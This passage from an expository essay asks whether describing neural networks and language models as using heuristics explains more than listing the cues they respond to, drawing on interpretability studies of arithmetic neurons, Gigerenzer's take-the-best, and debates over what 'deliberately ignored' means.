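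Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found similar reuse in three Llama 3 models. They separately identified the most important neurons for equations, word problems and Python code. The overlap was greatest among the top 50–100 neurons per layer, which suggests a shared core. They also copied the shared neurons' activity from a format in which the model had solved a problem to one in which it had failed, which corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. This is weaker evidence of a shared core than the overlap is, because the copied activity came from the layers where a probe can already read the answer, so the copying may just have supplied that answer.

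The evidence therefore suggests that these models add using many narrow neurons that work as parts of a fairly systematic procedure. None of these studies identifies a comparable procedure for multiplication or division, so a bag of heuristics remains a better description of how the models do those operations.

### What a neuron ignores and what the network ignores

According to its listed rule, the layer-17 neuron responds the same way to 87, 92 and 97, so it ignores most of what distinguishes one number from another. The network as a whole does distinguish between numbers. Llama 3 8B gets 3% of additions wrong, so if we pick two random addition prompts that differ only in the second number, it gets both right at least 94% of the time. The correct answers differ, so changing the second number changes the model's answer in at least 94% of such pairs. The same argument applies to the first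 number.

If one simple rule governs the whole output, the network ignores whatever the rule ignores. BERT, for example, seemed to ignore word order when the subject and object were swapped. When a network adds up many rules, the output is certain to stay the same only if a change to the input affects none of them, although effects on several rules can also cancel out.

A neuron can also respond to a difference that the network's answer should ignore. In whole-number division, 44 ÷ 4 and 45 ÷ 4 both give 11, but a neuron that detects even numbers would respond to 44 and not to 45.

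A network that combines several narrow rules may still ignore information it needs. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) describes models' comparisons as weighted combinations of cues, none of which fully implements the correct rule. It also notes that more than one internal mechanism could fit this description. A hypothetical network could give a quantity one point for having the larger number and two for having the larger unit. It would correctly judge 2 kilograms to be more than 900 grams, but it would also judge 2 kilograms to be more than 3,000 grams, because it ignores how many grams make a kilogram.

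## Whether calling it a heuristic explains more than listing the cues

After testing which cues affect a network, a researcher can list the cues or describe the network as using a heuristic. A cue list states how strongly the output depends on each cue over a given range of inputs. A heuristic claim adds a decision rule, which specifies the order in which the network checks the cues, when it stops checking, and how it combines them into a decision. The claim also specifies the environments in which the rule works well. This extra detail is useful only if it helps predict or explain something that the list does not.

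### Two networks with the same cue list

The strength of a cue can be defined as the share of inputs for which changing only that cue changes the answer. Suppose two networks sort photographs of birds by three yes-or-no cues: whether the bird looks like a waterbird, whether there is water behind it, and whether the picture is a close-up. The first, a tallying network, answers "waterbird" if at least two of the cues are present. The second, a switching network, uses the bird's appearance in close-ups and the background in distant shots.

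| Bird looks like | Background | Picture | Tallying network | Switching network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird | water | close-up | waterbird | waterbird |
| waterbird | water | distant | waterbird | waterbird |
| waterbird | land | close-up | waterbird | waterbird |
| waterbird | land | distant | landbird | landbird |
| landbird | water | close-up | waterbird | landbird |
| landbird | water | distant | landbird | waterbird |
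| landbird | land | close-up | landbird | landbird |
| landbird | land | distant | landbird | landbird |

If all eight kinds of picture are equally common, every cue has a strength of 0.5 in both networks, because changing any one cue changes the network's answer for four of the eight kinds. The two networks therefore have identical cue lists, but they give different answers for every landbird in front of water.

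Knowing the rule also helps predict how a network will classify pictures that nobody has tested. Suppose a researcher starts with a close-up of a landbird in front of water and replaces the water with a city street. The tallying network should change its answer from "waterbird" to "landbird", while the switching network should keep answering "landbird". A strength of 0.5 is compatible with either result.

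A more detailed list of cues comes closer to stating the heuristic. For the switching network, listing the background's strength as 0 in close-ups and 1 in distant shots nearly states the rule. The most detailed list possible is a table that gives the answer for every combination of cues. With 30 cues that can each favour one option, the other or neither, the table would have about 206 trillion rows. Take-the-best produces all of those answers from the order of the cues and the direction of each, which take about 138 bits to write down.

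Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, link explanation to this kind of compression. They add that brevity is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Brevity is also not unique to heuristics, since thirty weights and an instruction to add them up are short too. A bare list lacks an instruction for combining the cues, which may or may not be a heuristic.

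Saying that the network uses a heuristic is also a claim about its environment. Suppose the bird's looks give the right label in 99% of close-ups and 70% of distant shots, while the background gives it in 60% of close-ups and 95% of distant shots. If half of the pictures are close-ups, the switching network is right 97% of the time, compared with 84.5% for using the bird alone and 77.5% for using the background alone. But if the backgrounds of distant shots stopped being informative, the switching network would fall to 74.5%, making it less accurate than using the bird alone. Predicting that drop requires knowing when the network uses each cue as well as how often.

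Cue lists are still more than descriptions. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner adopt the view that one thing causes another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second. A list based on paired tests meets that standard, so it can explain why a network called a particular duck a waterbird. It identifies causes but doesn't show how they work together.

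### When both descriptions predict the same choices

When its weights are steeply ordered, a weighted sum of yes-or-no cues always makes the same choice as take-the-best, so saying that a network computing such a sum uses take-the-best does not change the choices we predict. The economist Milton Friedman would not have objected, since he argued in 1953 that a theory should be judged only by its predictions, even if it describes a process that obviously does not occur. Gigerenzer (2024), in *Can psychology learn from the natural sciences?*, rejects such "as-if" theories in favour of models of the actual process, and points out that Kepler's ellipses were both more realistic and simpler than Ptolemy's circles.

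For people, the choice between the two depends partly on what psychologists can measure. Gigerenzer writes in *How to Explain Behavior?* that mental processes are not directly observable and that more than one explanation is usually possible. Researchers who have a network's parameters can read and change every value inside it, so they have less reason to settle for an as-if account.

They first have to decide what "stopping" could mean. An ordinary image classifier carries out the same operations on every input, so it cannot save time by ending a search early. It can stop only in the sense that the remaining cues lose their effect once one cue separates the options. A network could do this with a gate that blocks later cues whenever an earlier one has separated the options.

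In the earlier example of the two towns, the football team has a weight of 4, the university 2 and the station 1. The team favours town A and the other two cues favour town B, so A leads by 4 − 2 − 1 = 1. A researcher then changes the network's internal value for the university so that it favours A. In a weighted sum, this would raise A's lead to 4 + 2 − 1 = 5.

| Network | Choice | Output probability | Internal total |
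|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | A, as before | unchanged | unchanged |
| Steep weights | A, as before | rises | rises from 1 to 5 |
| Steep weights, last step keeps only the sign | A, as before | unchanged | rises from 1 to 5 |

Output probabilities are enough to distinguish the gate from ordinary steep weights. They are not enough in the last row, where only the internal total shows that the network added up all the cues. The researcher should also repeat the change for two towns without a football team. The university should then matter in all three networks, and if it doesn't, the researcher has probably changed the wrong value. Millière and Buckner also mention that activity must be capable of being wrong to count as representing a cue. If the activity indicates a university in a town that has none, the network should decide as if the town had one.

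Internal evidence can therefore restore the difference, but the predictions it helps with are about how the network responds to damage or further training. If the team's weight fell from 4 to 2.5, both networks with steep weights would switch to town B, because 2.5 − 2 − 1 is negative. The gated network would still choose A as long as the weaker signal closed the gate.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the activity at each layer. Take-the-best is behaviourally faithful to all three networks, but it could be explanatorily faithful only to the gate. Even there, psychologists state the rule without layers, so someone has to add where the network holds each cue and where it compares them.

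Chow (2011), in *Heuristics, Concepts, and Cognitive Architecture*, makes a similar distinction. Planets satisfy the laws of physics because their motion fits those laws, but no rule guides them. Following a rule requires representing it. Chow places acting in accordance with a rule between these two, as a case where the rule has a causal role but isn't represented. Chow argues that heuristic reasoning requires at least acting in accordance with a rule. On that view, the networks with steep weights only satisfy take-the-best, while the network with the gate acts in accordance with it.

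Researchers disagree about whether a network has one correct description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a single ideal explanation to aim for. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reply to this kind of view that mechanisms contain other mechanisms, and that the best level of description depends on what the researcher wants to do. The arithmetic findings favour Williams and colleagues, since descriptions in terms of single neurons and in terms of the circles they form both seem accurate for the same addition. But no choice of level makes the gate and the weighted sum equally correct, because the university either changes the internal total or does not.

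### "Heuristic" as a one-word explanation

Gigerenzer, who did much to make heuristics a subject of exact models, has also complained for decades about the empty use of such terms. His article "Surrogates for Theories" (1998), quoted at length in the blog post *Theories in Psychology* (2013), describes one-word explanations, which are broad nouns that relate to a phenomenon but specify "no underlying mechanism or theoretical structure". His examples in a 2009 version of the argument, the Association for Psychological Science's *Surrogates for Theory*, include "representativeness", which psychologists have used to explain both why gamblers expect a run of reds to end and why basketball fans expect a run of successful shots to continue. In the same article, he objects to theories that label one of two mental systems "heuristic" without saying what the heuristics are.

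It is easy to make the same mistake with language models. In the paired tests of hidden constraints, models sometimes recommended walking when the car had to be at the destination, and sometimes recommended driving when nothing required the car. Someone could attribute the first error to a "distance heuristic" and the second to a "car heuristic", but without a rule for which heuristic applies when they conflict, the two labels fit any answer.

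Part of the problem is that "heuristic" has several established meanings. Chow reviews four, beginning with that of the mathematician George Pólya, who studied methods of discovery. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, Pólya thought heuristics were needed to find a proof and analysis to check it. Herbert Simon, who had studied with Pólya, brought the idea into the study of decisions.

| Tradition | What a heuristic is | Example |
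|---|---|---|
| Pólya | a method for finding a solution | draw a diagram |
| Simon | a way to find an option that is good enough | take the first house that meets a set standard |
| Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky | a principle of judgement that saves effort but can cause systematic errors | judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind |
| Gigerenzer | an exact rule that exploits the structure of an environment | take-the-best |

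Many authors instead define a heuristic as any procedure that does not guarantee a correct or optimal answer. Chow objects that hardly any real problem has a procedure that guarantees such an answer, so the definition covers almost everything people do. It would also cover every classifier that makes mistakes.

The psychological definition used so far, a strategy that leaves out part of the information, has the same problem when applied to networks. A typical image classifier discards some of its input whatever rule it uses, so "this network uses a heuristic" is almost certain to be true. The statement is informative only when someone specifies what the network leaves out and how it decides from the rest.

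Chow's own definition is narrower. It covers only procedures that aim for a good-enough result, take few mental resources, exploit the way information is organised and draw on concepts. Chow therefore doubts one of Gigerenzer's animal examples, the copepod, a tiny crustacean that turns to get the most light on its flat eye. This seems to Chow to be a response to a stimulus, with no concepts involved.

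Image classifiers would probably fail this test as well. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that deep networks have only stand-ins for concepts, internal structures that provide some of the abilities that concepts give people but break down in ways a concept would not. If so, a classifier's rule would be at most a computational or perceptual heuristic by Chow's standard, and Chow sets both categories aside. It is also hard to argue that the rule saves resources, because the classifier does the same amount of computation on every picture. The meta-learned networks did reduce description length, but not time.

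Whether the copepod or the classifier "really" has a heuristic makes no difference to what either will do next. Stating the rule does. Gigerenzer's favourite illustration is the recognition heuristic. Suppose that when someone recognises only one of two cities, the recognised city is the larger one 80% of the time, and that when they recognise both, what they know gives the right answer 60% of the time. A person who recognises half of the cities will face one recognised city in half of the pairs, two in a quarter and none in a quarter:

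share correct = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.675

A person with the same knowledge validity who recognises every city can never use the heuristic and gets only 60% right. The person who recognises fewer cities should score about eight percentage points higher, but nobody could predict this from the entry "recognition affects the choice" in a cue list. In a 2006 study that Gigerenzer cites, amateur tennis players who recognised half of the Wimbledon entrants predicted the matches at least as well as the official rankings did.

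The heuristic's precision also makes it easier to refute. Moshagen and Hilbig discuss evidence that people use other knowledge too, which would not contradict the vaguer claim that "people rely on familiarity."

### Networks as bags of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues applied the term "bag of heuristics" only to arithmetic, and they supported that description by switching off neurons. A much more general hypothesis is that everything a network does comes from heuristics like these. On this view, each layer learns many simple functions during training, such as looking up a value or checking a condition, and later layers use their results.

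An obvious objection to the hypothesis that a network works by combining simple functions is that it rules nothing out. Every network consists of units that multiply, add and apply a simple function, so anything it could do fits the hypothesis. A defender could add that people will be able to understand the functions. That claim is testable, but it doesn't follow from the hypothesis, and understanding the parts doesn't guarantee understanding the whole. For example, a logic gate is easy to understand, but a diagram of the billions of gates in a processor explains very little about the program the processor is running.

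Limiting the number and size of the rules in the bag would turn the idea into a real claim. A network that gives a yes-or-no answer from ten yes-or-no cues can face 1,024 combinations of cues, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible ways to answer. A bag with no size limit can reproduce all of them, because it can use a separate rule for each combination. If the bag can hold at most 20 rules, each mentioning no more than three cues, and the network answers "yes" when any rule applies, there are 1,160 possible rules and at most about 2²⁰⁴ different bags. This limited hypothesis excludes nearly all the possible ways to answer, so a researcher who found a network that fits it would have learned something.

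Even without a limit, the hypothesis could be useful as advice to look for small rules instead of single features. But this advice is not an explanation, and finding such rules in one task is weak evidence about other tasks.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the phrase quite differently. They mention "bags of faulty heuristics" alongside memorised answers, as things a network may use instead of a genuine algorithm. The work on addition casts doubt on that contrast, because neurons that each follow a narrow rule seem to form a fairly systematic procedure together. Whether the network uses heuristics or an algorithm is therefore a poor question here, and it resembles another substitute for theory on Gigerenzer's list, the pair of opposites that researchers never get beyond. It is more useful to ask how the narrow rules combine and on which inputs the combination fails.

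### Cues that have no name

Listing a network's cues and calling its strategy a heuristic both require words for the cues, and Boge points out that such words may not exist. In the usual Clever Hans case, a network succeeds for a bad reason, such as relying on a source tag in a picture of a horse. In what Boge calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem, a network succeeds because it has found features that work well on new data, but that people cannot easily recognise and have no concept for.

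Boge's examples come from science, where networks process data that people understand poorly. AlphaFold2, a network from Google DeepMind, predicted protein structures to within experimental accuracy in about two-thirds of the test cases in a 2020 competition. A staff member at Foldit, an online protein-folding game, said that AlphaFold's better predictions had not directly improved anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

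This conflicts with what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They consider the principle a precondition for their field's success, which gives them a reason to hope it is true but is not evidence that it is. Boge does not refute it either, because people can acquire new concepts. The traces that cameras leave in photographs are invisible, but researchers could describe them once they thought to look at compression settings. If researchers searched for a long time with good tools and still could not describe a feature, that would be evidence against the principle.

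A cue list loses more of its value than a rule does when the cues have no names. Suppose a network's decision depends on an unnamed direction in its internal activity, and on a second direction only when activity along the first is close to zero. Listing the two directions is nearly useless, but the rule can still be used to predict what will happen when someone changes the activity along either one. A doctor or biologist can't use the rule to identify which new cases to watch for without first running the network on those cases.

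### What a heuristic explanation has to provide

Taken together, these arguments suggest five requirements:

- The claim states how the cues are ordered and combined, in enough detail for someone else to compute the answer to any input in the stated range.
- It fixes its adjustable numbers before the test. Gigerenzer criticises theories of choice whose proponents fit the numbers again for every new set of data.
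- It identifies inputs, or changes to the network, for which a rival rule with the same cues would give a different result.
- It says in which environments the rule is accurate, and measures this from the data instead of inferring it from the network's success.
- If it is a claim about the process, changes to the network's internal activity have the effects that the rule's steps imply.

The word-overlap rule for sentence pairs meets most of these requirements. Anyone can apply it, McCoy and colleagues measured how often it works in the training set, and it was precise enough for their tests to show where BERT departed from it.

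For the network that sorted stars and moons by location, the rule and the list of cues are almost the same, because with only one cue there is nothing to order or combine. For most of the models asked about the car wash, the two descriptions differ, but the word "heuristic" still adds nothing. Distance and the goal both shifted the models' preference between walking and driving, and a rough weighted sum describes that well. The experiments provide no evidence that the models search the cues in a particular order or stop considering a cue at some point.

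### Three readings of "deliberately ignored"

People sometimes say that a network deliberately ignored a cue, but the evidence needed to show this depends on what they mean. They could mean that a designer removed the cue's influence, that training selected for insensitivity to it, or that the network ignores the cue when doing so helps and uses it otherwise.

Showing that a designer deliberately made a network ignore a cue requires a record of what the designer did and why, and a test that it worked. For example, a developer might convert every training picture to grey so that the network cannot rely on colour. The test is needed because information about a removed cue can remain in the data in another form, as information about patients' sex did in the chest X-ray models.

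Training selects for ignoring a cue only if responding to it would have increased the training error or some penalty. Adversarial training is a clear case, because it penalises a network for changing its answer when an image changes slightly. It can also select for something no designer wanted, such as the excessive invariance that Jacobsen reported.

Networks ignore many cues that training never selected against. In the pictures that joined a digit to a vehicle, for example, using the vehicle would not have increased the error. A researcher could test whether training selected against a cue by making a trained network respond slightly to it and measuring the training error again. A response to the vehicle in the right direction should lower the error slightly, while any response to a cue that training selected against should raise it. Training several networks from the same starting point,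 with and without the penalty, would provide a second check.

The remaining reading comes closest to what people mean when they say someone chose to disregard a fact. The switching network seems to fit it. In close-ups, the background predicts the correct label only 60% of the time and the bird 99%, so the network loses no accuracy by ignoring the background. In distant shots, it uses the background. To show this in a real network, a researcher would have to show that it encodes the background in both kinds of picture but responds to it only in distant shots.

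That would still not show that the network drops the cue because doing so helps. It may respond only to the close-up, which happened to coincide with unhelpful backgrounds in training. The test is to reverse this, making the background the better guide in close-ups, and give the system feedback. A classifier with fixed parameters will go on ignoring the background, but a system that learns within a task might start to use it, as the meta-learned networks could when they had to estimate weights from feedback.

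Language models' answers to the paired questions also look like conditional use. Distance should determine the recommendation when the constraint is absent and have no influence when it is present, and the better models usually changed their recommendation accordingly. But the recommendation can change even if distance keeps some influence, as it did in GPT-OSS-120B, where the goal of washing the car outweighed it.

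### Deliberate ignorance in people

Psychologists have a stricter notion. *Homo Ignorans* (Hertwig and Engel, 2016) defines deliberate ignorance as "the conscious choice not to seek or use knowledge". A typical example is someone who knows they could see the result of a genetic test and decides not to.

Networks differ from this person in several ways. A classifier doesn't choose whether to receive the background, which arrives with the rest of the picture, so the network can at most fail to use it. The purpose also differs, because *Homo Ignorans* describes deliberate ignorance as a choice to seek uncertainty instead of reducing it, whereas the switching network drops the background without losing accuracy. The definition of deliberate ignorance also requires consciousness, and Boge sees little evidence of that in present systems.

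Unconscious processes count as heuristics too, so a network could meet every requirement for a heuristic explanation without ignoring anything deliberately. Conversely, the person with the unopened test result is deliberately ignoring information but may not be using any heuristic.

A language model that writes "the distance does not matter here" before it answers comes closer to choosing to ignore a cue than an image classifier does. The sentence alone is weak evidence, because models' written reasoning often leaves out cues that changed the answer. A researcher could delete the sentence, or replace it with its opposite, and check whether distance regains its influence on the answer. If it did, the sentence would be part of how the model ignores distance, but this would not settle whether the model made a conscious choice.

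The best argument against the word "deliberately" is that it merges claims that need different evidence and suggests the one that is hardest to support. It can also misplace responsibility. If a hospital's network misses a disease because its developers trained it on unsuitable images, saying "the network deliberately ignored the symptoms" draws attention away from the people who chose the images. More exact wording can be just as short, such as "training penalised any response to the cue" or "the network uses the background only in distant shots". The word is fine when it describes what people did, as in "the developers deliberately removed colour", which their records can confirm.
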